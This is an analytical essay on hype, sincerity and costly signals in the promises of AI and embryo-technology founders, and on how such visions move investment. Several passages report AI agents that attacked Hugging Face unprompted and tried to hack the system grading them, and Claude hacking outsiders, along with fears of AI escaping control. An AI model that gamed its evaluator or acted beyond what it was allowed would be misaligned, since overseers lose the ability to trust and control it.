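In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves instead criticizes founders for setting their promises so far ahead that nobody can test them. Ordinary hype gathers around a product or a breakthrough and often ends in disappointment. He defines deep hype as a promise to transform civilization at some undefined date, with so many open questions around it that people can hardly verify it now. Such a promise can keep attracting money and attention because the disappointment never comes.

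Amodei's forecast for biology is hard to test because its five to ten years begin only once AI outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Someone who waits ten years and sees no cure for cancer cannot call him wrong without showing that such AI had arrived.

Belsunces studied statements and documents from AGI's promoters and identified nine uncertainties that keep deep hype going. Four concern the technology itself:

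- Researchers do not agree on what AGI means, or on how general it would have to be. A company can therefore say that it is close to AGI under whichever definition suits it.
- Nobody knows exactly what AGI would be for. Hassabis has said it could cure terrible diseases, find new energy sources and eventually help people colonize the galaxy. A promise this broad can survive many failures, whereas a company that promises insulin either makes insulin or does not.
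- The expected date varies. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. In autumn 2024 Altman put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away, and Amodei said powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later.
- AGI has no clear business model. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to count it as achieved once it generated at least $100 billion in profit.

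The other five concern what AGI would do to the world: who would govern it, what would happen to jobs and wealth, which country would dominate, whether humanity would survive, and what people today owe to the future. Belsunces argues that hope and fear both create urgency. Altman expects AGI to make many goods far cheaper, which makes delay look harmful. Military analysts compare AGI to nuclear technology, a comparison that encourages governments to race and helps justify projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder."

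Some of these examples are easier to check than Belsunces allows. Legg's date is only two years away, and an accountant could tell whether OpenAI had made $100 billion in profit. Developers also release models in the meantime, so people can see whether AI is improving. Belsunces grants that visible progress lends AGI credibility. But as AI progresses, for example to models that finish a day's skilled software work, his word "fiction" describes the whole enterprise less well.

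He is also inconsistent about whether AGI is possible. He calls its feasibility controversial, then says AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible." If the question is open, he cannot use a negative answer as a premise. And if the promises can't be checked, nobody can know yet that they are exaggerated. His evidence supports a narrower claim, that vagueness makes it hard to prove founders wrong.

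A distant forecast can be specific. Climate scientists describe conditions decades away, but they also publish nearer predictions that others can check against measured temperatures. A founder could likewise state which diseases he or she expects AI to help cure, and by which year.

### When "if" becomes "now that"

Philosophers can help a distant promise along by debating its consequences too early. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, made this objection to ethicists who were discussing nanotechnology and human enhancement. He described a kind of argument that begins with a mere possibility and ends by demanding action, as though the possibility had become a fact on the way. His clearest example is the campaign to end aging:

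1. If people could ever stop aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepts this.
2. Some researchers say that they may be able to stop aging.
3. Anyone who questions their research is therefore complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

By the third step the "if" has vanished. Andreessen took the same shortcut with AI sixteen years later.

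Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource and thinks this kind of argument wastes it. He contrasts it with the response to global warming, in which people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. Nobody asked ethicists to consider life under water. He wants the public to ask why it should accept a promise now, rather than what the future will bring.

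Nordmann was particularly skeptical of extrapolation. According to notes from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, patients who could not move could transmit 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or roughly five letters, about four years later. The notes included a suggestion that, at that rate of improvement, patients might communicate at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023, two research teams in California reported implants that let paralyzed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, about half that speed. The forecast was too early, but it came closer than his criticism implied it would. The implants decode attempts to speak, so his separate doubt about machines that read thoughts still stands.

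Nordmann also criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was treating a lack of certainty as a reason to take something seriously. Yet a small chance of a huge loss can deserve attention. A 1 percent chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million lives. But anyone can produce a large number by imagining a large enough disaster, so the argument needs evidence that the chance is 1 percent and not one in a billion. Nordmann was right to ask for that evidence, though there is far more of it for AI now than in 2007.

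Reproductive technology was his example of ethics done well, because discussion had always followed soon after new techniques. But that can be too late, since ethicists who waited for someone to use embryo editing before discussing it would have begun after He Jiankui announced the first births in 2018.

### What the academic literature assumes

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) took up Nordmann's argument in a review of academic papers on existential risk from AI. On September 27, 2024, they searched two scholarly databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They recorded on a coding sheet how it defined AI and linked it to existential risk, what it assumed about timing and probability, and which material, economic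 and political conditions it discussed.

Many of the papers treated AI as a competitor to humans. A large share defined dangerous AI by properties such as consciousness or sentience, and tended to assume, without showing how, that machines would acquire them. Numerical estimates were common and varied widely. One philosopher argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while two others thought that one way of building AI agents could cut the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make guesses look precise. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, data centers and institutions on which AI depends.

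That last finding is the most useful, because the supply of chips could slow AI down and some forecasts leave it out. The others are harder to weigh because Bareis and colleagues give their results in words such as "many" and "almost no." A reader cannot tell whether "many" means 25 papers or 60. They acknowledge that the databases do not cover every view in the field and that critics of the idea seem to publish elsewhere.

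They conclude that existential risks from AI are closer to "wishful worries," problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritize. This goes beyond their evidence, since the conclusion of the 81 papers could be true even if the arguments in them are bad. Their search also ended before most of the capability results that bear on whether AI could escape human control. Those results can change how plausible the papers' subject looks, though they don't change what the papers left out.

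The review also did not test whether founders exaggerate for profit. Bareis and colleagues say that powerful companies use the AGI story to raise their value, but they studied academic papers, only one of which explicitly examined the companies' interests. They also suggest that the ties of Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the center of US policymaking. That is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's desire for AI to develop faster and without constraints.

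### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

Critics can help promote a technology by overstating what it can do. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that both depends on a technology's hype and feeds it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of US senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that emotion-recognition software could help governments pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. People do not express emotions in a uniform way, which is a good reason to doubt that the software can do this. A law based on Merkley's fear might stop police from using the software at protests but let employers keep using it to judge job applicants. The law would also reinforce the makers' claim that their software works.

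The pattern is much older than AI. In 1923 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that pregnancy outside the body would be possible by 1950. His friend Aldous Huxley mocked such promises in the novel *Brave New World*, and Audétat credits this satire with making Haldane's vision famous. Vinsel sees a related problem in universities. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complains that researchers who denounce technology's harms often study hyped inventions that aren't causing those harms, because few people use them yet.

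Vinsel's charge is fair only if the company's claim is false. A critic who repeats an accurate claim about a dangerous product is giving a useful warning, and someone has to test the product to find out whether the claim is accurate. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, worry that critics of AI now rely too heavily on calling it hype, a con or a bubble. They point to people who lost visas because AI tools flagged their speech, and to a growing jobs crisis. A critic who focuses on arguing that AI does not work may have little to say to someone who has lost a job to it.

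In reproductive biotechnology, bioethicists writing in Scientific American about Nucleus Genomics made the same charge against the company's opponents. When Nucleus launched its $5,999 embryo service in 2025, critics spoke of designer babies and eugenics. According to one headline, the future shown in the film *GATTACA*, in which genetically selected people rule over everyone else, had arrived. The bioethicists would share those concerns if the service did what the company claimed. They think it does not, and that the headline therefore credited Nucleus with an ability it only claims to have.

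A regulator who believed the headline would debate whether to let parents select embryos for intelligence, while one who believed the bioethicists would check the company's advertising and ask why genetic counseling is optional. The bioethicists fear that parents will reject healthy embryos because of weak predictions, or will expect a child to live up to an "optimized" future they think they have paid for.

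Nucleus says its service helps people, and the bioethicists themselves found no sign of the deliberate deception that marked Theranos. They go too far when they say the product gives parents no control over a child's biological future, since ASRM estimates that choosing an embryo by its score can slightly lower a child's risk of type 1 diabetes.

Some objections to designer babies do not depend on whether the technology works. One critic of the launch complained that it treated children as marketable goods. Parents who pay to choose the cleverest embryo are shopping for a child in that sense even if the prediction is worthless, and the child may grow up knowing that they tried to buy intelligence.

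## The founders' view: sincere forecasts and necessary goals

Amodei opened *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he usually talks about AI's dangers rather than its benefits. He expects most of the benefits to arrive anyway, because companies can earn money from them. The risks depend much more on what people choose to do, so warning about them can make more difference than promising benefits. Fear motivates people, he wrote, but "we need hope as well," so he described the benefits to give people facing danger something to work toward.

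Founders who defend their forecasts mostly argue that warnings give people time to prepare and that promises give them a goal. Neither argument requires the forecast to be exact. Amodei called his own predictions guesses and said they could easily be wrong, but he also said he meant them sincerely.

### The promises of 2024

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) argued that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, improves predictably as developers give it more resources, and that enough resources would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought this possible within "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*). Two thousand days after the essay's publication would be March 2030, and five thousand would be June 2038.

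According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, Altman's essay also said that AI needs a great deal of energy and many chips, and that computing power must become cheaper. He warned that if it stays scarce, wars could break out over it and AI could become a tool for the rich. Preventing this would mean building more of the infrastructure that OpenAI itself needs. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler asked why Altman had published the essay just then. He suggested that it might help close a funding round of more than $6 billion, but allowed that Altman might simply have had some free time. Altman would have had to raise the money even if he believed every word, so the timing is weak evidence of whether he was sincere.

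Amodei's essay gives readers more reasoning to check. His forecast for biology has four steps:

1. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed.
2. He estimates that biology gets about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as CRISPR, and that these few discoveries drive more than half of its progress.
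3. He argues that more talent would find such tools sooner. The same few researchers often make several of them, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.
4. He concludes that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

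The third step is the weakest. A discovery looks overdue only after somebody has made it, and Amodei's examples leave out equally clever searches that found nothing. Researchers who make several major discoveries may also owe part of their success to better laboratories and more funding.

His forecast for cancer allows a simple calculation. He notes that death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. If that continued for a century, the share of today's death rate that remained would be

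0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

That is a fall of 87 percent, which supports Amodei's claim that the current trend would eliminate most cancer. After 50 years, the lower end of his range, the fall would be 64 percent. He also suggests that reductions of 95 percent or more are possible, but at 2 percent a year that would take about 148 years. To reach 95 percent in his compressed century, AI would have to do more than speed up the existing trend. He hopes for selective drugs that stop cancer early.

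Amodei also expects embryo screening to prevent most mental illness. He acknowledges that many genes contribute to psychiatric disease, so parents might unknowingly select against good traits that share those genes.

### What they said in 2026

By January 2026 Amodei was writing mainly about danger. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) said that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether we had the maturity to use it. He also criticized "doomerism," calling the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. Sociologists of expectations similarly argue that promises about technology can be self-fulfilling.

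In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In four years, AI models had gone from barely being able to write a working line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Laws take years to pass, so he wanted officials to start work before the danger was obvious.

In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems. He wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the OpenAI incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and tried to hack into the system that graded their performance.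 Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Like that warning, the promise in the same essay has a date. Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years," which means between 2031 and 2036. In 2024 he counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI instead. Belsunces's complaint that founders promise things at no particular time now applies less to Amodei than it did then, although "could" still does not commit him to the outcome.

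Amodei did not support a slowdown in 2023, when others proposed one. He says the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and that studying them for this purpose would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic's position had also changed. By September it was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown that keeps everyone in place. Under either explanation, we would expect Amodei to change his mind at about this time, so the date of his essay is not evidence for one over the other.

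Karpf reports that Altman responded favorably to the proposal, five months after accusing Anthropic of marketing through fear. In December, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz titled a section of *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace."

Both founders' companies are still building. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as impossible to arrange and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also argues that developers' choices change the odds of disaster, so a careful company can reduce the total risk by taking part. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI development to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed.

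### What insiders can see

Founders can observe systems that the public cannot. According to Constantin's *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (2026), Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June. Until then, only its staff and a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Anyone at Anthropic who warned about AI-assisted hacking that spring was describing a model the company was already running, while most critics had to judge the warning from older models.

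This advantage is real but narrow. People with access to Mythos can see what it can do to a computer network, but not whether AI will cure Alzheimer's disease by 2036 or how voters will react to losing their jobs. The advantage may also be short-lived, since Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

Agreement among insiders is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who expect AI to be powerful are more likely to join an AI company. The secrecy that gives founders knowledge outsiders lack would also hide a bluff. In his September essay, Amodei proposes a partial solution in which outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. If the evaluators can publish what they find, outsiders will not have to rely only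 on the founder's account.

Founders add that some of them warned of AI's risks before they had anything to sell. Altman did so publicly in February 2015, before OpenAI was founded. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Nolan (2026) notes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company had a safety team before it had a product.

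So Amodei did not invent his fears to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model. But warnings can also attract researchers, whom a new AI laboratory needs before it needs customers. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Amodei says many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices, and that he asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down. He offers this as evidence that safety can spread through competition. It also means Anthropic's reputation for caution was valuable for recruiting from the beginning.

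### Four founders in reproductive biotechnology

The founders of embryo companies promise individual families a healthier child. None has built a company's public case around a warning on the scale of human extinction. They also disagree about why their work is justified, partly depending on whether they screen embryos or edit them.

Siddiqui argues that Orchid's screening prevents disease, and she imagines it as the ordinary way to have a baby. Her argument is strongest for single-gene disorders and weaker for conditions such as heart disease, where choosing an embryo by its score only changes the odds. "Prevent" also has an unusual meaning here. A doctor who prevents a stroke helps a particular patient, but screening does not make any embryo healthier. It lets parents choose to have a different child, and they may reasonably prefer one with a lower risk.

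Sadeghi's case for Nucleus depends more on parents' right to information. He thinks that if a laboratory can read something in an embryo's DNA, parents should be able to see it and decide whether it matters. This can justify reports on height and intelligence, which do not prevent disease. It also avoids the common objection that the information brings little benefit, because people can have a right to it anyway. But an inaccurate or badly explained score can leave parents knowing less than they think they do, so a company that appeals to the right to know takes on a duty to show how uncertain its predictions are. Critics in Scientific American accused Nucleus of failing to do this.

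Harrington's promise for embryo editing holds only if the technology proves safe. Finding out requires research, which Preventive exists to do. A critic can accept his statement and still expect that the technology won't prove safe.

Tie gives a similar reason for Origin Genomics, and she and Harrington both favor doing this research in the open. He Jiankui kept his experiment largely secret until the first edited babies were born, when it was too late for other scientists to stop him. A company that reports its work on mice and donated embryos gives other scientists a chance to find mistakes before anyone becomes pregnant. But openness cannot settle whether editing should lead to births at all, and it helps only if the companies publish their failures, which their investors may not welcome.

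Clinics already sell screening, so a critic can ask Siddiqui and Sadeghi for evidence that today's reports work. Harrington and Tie have no treatment to defend, so the dispute with them is mainly about whether research they call exploratory will create pressure to use its results.

### When a warning costs something

A costly signal is a statement or action that someone would find too burdensome to fake. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. An employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would find the degree harder to earn.

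For a founder's warning, let B be what the founder gains from being believed, such as attention, investment and staff. Let C be the cost of giving the warning and acting on it. Let V be the value the founder places on the harm that the warning might prevent. A founder who does not believe in the danger gains B − C. One who does believe in it gains B + V − C. The warning separates them when

B < C < B + V

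Suppose the publicity from a warning is worth $100 million, delaying a product costs $300 million, and a worried founder values the harm avoided at $500 million. An unworried founder would lose $200 million by giving the warning and acting on it, and so keeps quiet. A worried founder would come out $300 million ahead, and so speaks. If the delay cost only $50 million, both would speak, and the public couldn't tell from the warning whether the founder was worried.

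The test is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom measure B, and a founder may honestly disagree with them about C. It also shows only whether the speaker believes the warning, not whether it is true, since people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos's hacking ability is a good case for the test. A warning alone is easy to issue, and Altman called this one marketing. But Anthropic also gave up sales by delaying the model's general release. In a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." If GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up by October, Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale for about half of the eight months in which it led that competitor. A founder who thought the model harmless would have had to value the publicity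 more than those four months of sales. That is possible, since the limited release also drew attention to Mythos's power. But it seems an expensive way to advertise, so the warning probably passes the test.

Other warnings from the same company are weaker evidence of sincerity. Its filing to sell shares includes more than 90 pages of risks, among them "existential risks to humanity," according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Even a company that considered extinction very unlikely would have good reason to include those words, because investors can sue over risks it leaves out.

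Asking for regulation falls in between, since it can hurt a company politically. *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US senator accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic went public. Amodei says the company also took a political risk when it supported SB 53, California's AI safety law. But a rule that slows every company equally may do little harm to the leader. Amodei makes this point in favor of coordinated pacing in his September essay, writing that it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." By the costly-signal test, this makes the proposal weaker evidence of what he believes, though it may also make the proposal more likely to succeed.

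The statement that launched the reproductive biotechnology company Origin Genomics in March 2026 committed it to limit itself to research and to focus on severe inherited diseases. The first commitment barely restricts it in the United States, where the FDA cannot review a trial of embryo editing. A founder who hoped to produce an edited baby as soon as possible could have signed it without changing any plans. The second would mean giving up a potentially larger market in traits such as height, but only if the company kept to it after the law changed. Tie had replaced one company and its mission with another in about seven months.

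So the statement fails the test, but that doesn't make it dishonest, because a sincere founder would have written much the same thing. Tie could make it more informative by letting an outside board set the company's safety thresholds in advance, promising to publish failed experiments, and ruling out moving the work to a country with looser laws. Each of these commitments would hinder a founder who privately intended to rush.

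### "Not a safe AI company"

The main objection to the founders' defense is that their conduct does not match their words. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI even as the company warns that such systems could escape human control and leave too much power in a few hands. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company."

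Amodei had signed the same nonprofit's extinction warning in 2023. This time the signers included the Nobel Prize–winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the Harvard geneticist George Church. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 names by November 24. The share sale nevertheless raised over $81 billion, the most in history.

*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes an unusually broad coalition that includes both people who fear that AI will kill everyone and accelerationists who want it built as fast as possible. This breadth makes the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's complaint, but it also means that the signers cannot all agree on how dangerous AI is. Their signatures are better evidence that many informed people distrust Anthropic's image than that its products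 are more dangerous than its competitors'. Some signers also have interests of their own, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

Constantin summarizes three more specific charges from the Center for AI Safety's announcement. The Center said that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a central advantage. It said that in February the company weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous models, by dropping its commitments to pause on its own. It also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

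In late November, Nolan quoted an Anthropic spokesperson's response to such criticism, which was that the company remained true to its aim of showing that it could build AI carefully and succeed commercially. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a fuller answer that Amodei gave Calvin in October. Calvin had listed nine actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's mission, including deals for $500 billion in computing power and the use of Claude to lead 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. Besides the Mythos delay, they included strict biological safeguards, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a gift of 5 percent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

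Amodei said Calvin's examples about computing power and AI development were ordinary business from before he called for a slowdown. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, including a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration after Claude had hacked outsiders. He defended the new safety policy by saying it gave the company flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions had substantial downsides, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

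Racing to build AI does not show whether a founder is sincere. Someone who believes that others will build dangerous AI anyway may honestly conclude that a careful company should lead, but a cynical founder would race too. Amodei argues that a leader can more easily pull others toward good practices, which he calls a "race to the top," though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His argument can excuse nearly any acceleration. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed."

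The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy is more damaging. Anthropic had promised to stop even if competitors carried on. A company that doubted the danger would have little reason to promise that, so the promise was some evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Anthropic dropped the promise about seven months before Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He may be right that a pause by one company would only hand the lead to a less careful one, but if so, that was also true when Anthropic made the promise.

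In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. With the earlier commitments gone, that decision depends more on the company's own judgment. However, the evaluators now working inside the company may see some of the same evidence.

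## Do founder visions move money?

A founder's sincerity matters to investors only if it bears on what they might earn. When investment follows a grand vision, the vision may have persuaded investors, or they may have discounted it as ordinary sales talk and invested for other reasons.

In *Imagined Futures*, the sociologist Jens Beckert (2011) gives reasons to think that visions create belief. He distinguishes risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but nobody has a similar record for estimating the odds that an attempt to build AGI will succeed. Investors still have to decide, so they picture a future and act as if the picture were true. Beckert calls these pictures fictional expectations because they describe something nobody can yet observe, not because they are false.

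Beckert argues that financial models don't solve this problem. He calls calculations made under deep uncertainty "tranquilizers" because they help people act without knowing what will happen. An investor doesn't have to believe the vision, only that other people will believe it and pay more for the shares next year. Beckert's example of the same process in reverse is the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Investors took trouble in Thailand as a sign of trouble elsewhere, withdrew money from countries with very different economies, such as Korea, and so created the difficulties they had feared.

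The alternative is to treat a founder's vision as a signal, something investors can observe that may help them judge what they can't. Founders know more than outsiders about their own laboratories, but the founder of a weak company has every reason to sound as confident as the founder of a strong one. If investors understand this, they will discount the promise and look harder at test results, customers and the founder's record, and the vision will affect the company's price only to the extent that it informs them.

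### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose a company will be worth $10 billion in ten years if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Investors put the chance of success at 1 percent and want a return of 20 percent a year for waiting and taking the risk. The most they should pay for the whole company today is

0.01 × $10 billion ÷ 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $16 million

If a persuasive story raises investors' estimate of the chance of success from 1 percent to 2 percent, the price doubles to about $32 million, with no change in the product. If the story instead leads them to expect success in five years rather than ten, they should pay about $40 million, even if they still put the chance at 1 percent.

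An extra percentage point in the chance of success matters much less for a company that is already likely to succeed. An increase from 50 to 51 percent raises the company's price by only 2 percent. Visions should therefore have the most influence on long shots, such as embryo editing or an AI laboratory in its first year.

By Bayes' rule, the story should double the price only if founders who later succeed tell such stories about twice as often as founders who fail. Nearly everyone raising money predicts great success, so optimism alone should add almost nothing. A detailed technical argument that a weak team could not have written might add more.

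Beckert would object that nobody knew the chance was 1 percent. An investor with no data to separate 1 percent from 2 percent has little reason to stick to either estimate after hearing a vivid story. The disagreement is partly about how firmly investors hold their original estimate.

### A cure for cancer in the Sunday paper

EntreMed, a small biotechnology company in Maryland, is one of the clearest cases of publicity moving a share price. On Sunday, May 3, 1998, The New York Times published an article about two experimental drugs the company was developing, which had made tumors in mice shrink and disappear by cutting off their blood supply. EntreMed's shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. On Monday they rose as high as $85 before closing at $51.81, which added $509 million to the company's market value, according to CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998). That implies about 12.8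 million shares and a rise in market value from roughly $154 million to $663 million.

The article contained no new scientific findings. In the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, EntreMed's finance chief, Nelson Campbell, said the shares had soared because more people now knew about the research. The journal Nature had published results for one of the drugs the previous November, and the shares rose 28 percent that day, from about $11.90 to $15.25. By the Friday before the newspaper article, they had fallen back to near $11.90, so investors had already bid up the shares on this evidence and then changed their minds.

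The later rise lasted longer. EntreMed's shares closed above $30 over the next three weeks, although experts had warned on the first day that the drugs might not work in people and could take more than a decade to reach the market. The enthusiasm also spread to companies with similar drugs. The Los Angeles Times' *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity* reported that one of them, Sugen, gained 20 percent in a day.

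This is hard to explain if investors pay only for new information. Some buyers on Monday had probably never heard of EntreMed, so they may have responded sensibly to news that was new to them. But that would not explain why the price quadrupled only after a newspaper report, when better-informed shareholders already knew the news.

EntreMed is weaker evidence about founders because people credited the boldest prediction to the Nobel laureate James Watson, who denied making it. The prediction was that Judah Folkman, the scientist behind the research, would cure cancer within two years. The case is also famous because it was extreme, so a fair estimate of how publicity affects share prices would have to include the many hopeful articles that didn't move them.

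### AI announcements and AI talk

Investors in AI have also reacted late to public information. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, but share prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that adoption figures and outside analyses of the model had circulated by then. These investors therefore had new information, unlike EntreMed's. Market commentators attributed part of the reaction to DeepSeek's claims of unusually efficient training rather than to the model's capabilities. If they were right, the company's claims helped move prices, but other important news broke on the same days.

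The pattern is more regular across many releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Shares in the US firms most exposed to AI outperformed those in the least exposed firms by an average of about 1.1 percentage points from the day before a release to the day after. The gap was about 0.3 points for releases by other developers. This fits the signaling account, since a working model is better evidence than a promise. But companies usually launch models with demonstrations and large claims, so the returns over those three days may reflect the claims as well as the model itself.

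Investors also seem to distinguish between companies. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied firms whose business AI agents might take over, around three events in early 2026 connected with Anthropic's technology. After the February 24 event, trading in some of the firms was unusually heavy, but only some of their share prices fell sharply. Investors who had uncritically accepted a story about AI replacing office work would have sold more evenly.

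Established companies now talk about AI far more than they report using it. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, used a language model to sort 26,279 passages on AI from the filings of S&P 500 companies, the largest listed US firms, and corrected the results against 1,000 passages that a person had checked. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the number of AI passages per filing rose 6.3-fold. Passages describing actual use rose only 3.3-fold, so their share fell from about 26 percent to 13 percent. Most of the growth was in general or unclear statements, and comparatively little was in plans or trials. Some of these passages may describe real risks or investments rather than hype. Karasan did not measure whether shareholders reward companies for talking about AI.

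In *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, Basnet and colleagues (2025) classified the AI statements in US annual reports from 2005 to 2018 as actionable, speculative or irrelevant. According to the summary of their results in *FinAI-BERT* (2025), markets responded well to statements with concrete plans and disregarded vague ones. Firms with substantive statements also tended to spend more on research and file more patents.

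That is good evidence that investors discount empty talk, at least when they can compare it with a company's accounts. But the sample ends four years before ChatGPT's release, and the firms in it already had products and sales. An investor deciding whether to back a founder who has no product or sales has much less to compare the vision with.

### Thirty million dollars for embryo editing

In October 2025 Lucas Harrington announced Preventive, his embryo-editing company, with almost $30 million from private investors. An MIT Technology Review article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a nonprofit critical of embryo editing, called the funding the largest known investment in the technology. The US effectively bans starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) traces the ban to a rider of about 100 words that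 Congress has attached to spending bills every year for about a decade.

Preventive's backers include Sam Altman, his husband, Oliver Mulherin, and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, according to The Independent's *Sam Altman and husband reportedly working to genetically engineer babies*. Armstrong said he was interested because more than 300 million people live with genetic disease and it is far easier to correct a few cells in an embryo.

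The number of people who need embryo editing is much smaller, because most couples at risk can screen their embryos instead. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve parents almost certain to pass the disorder to every embryo. Harrington has suggested that editing might one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle. At the higher price, a dozen customers would bring in $60,000 a year. Even if the company charged $2 million, the price of some gene therapies for existing patients, they would bring in $24 million.

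An investor who wants a profit must therefore expect a wider market. Like Tie, Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, thinks safe editing could also help women with few embryos. Sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands of couples whose embryos would all have sickle cell disease. Armstrong has spoken privately of a "Gattaca stack" of technologies for optimizing children, a Wall Street Journal reporter said on KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, but Preventive says it is concerned only with disease. In each case, the return depends on customers and laws that do not yet exist, as Beckert would expect.

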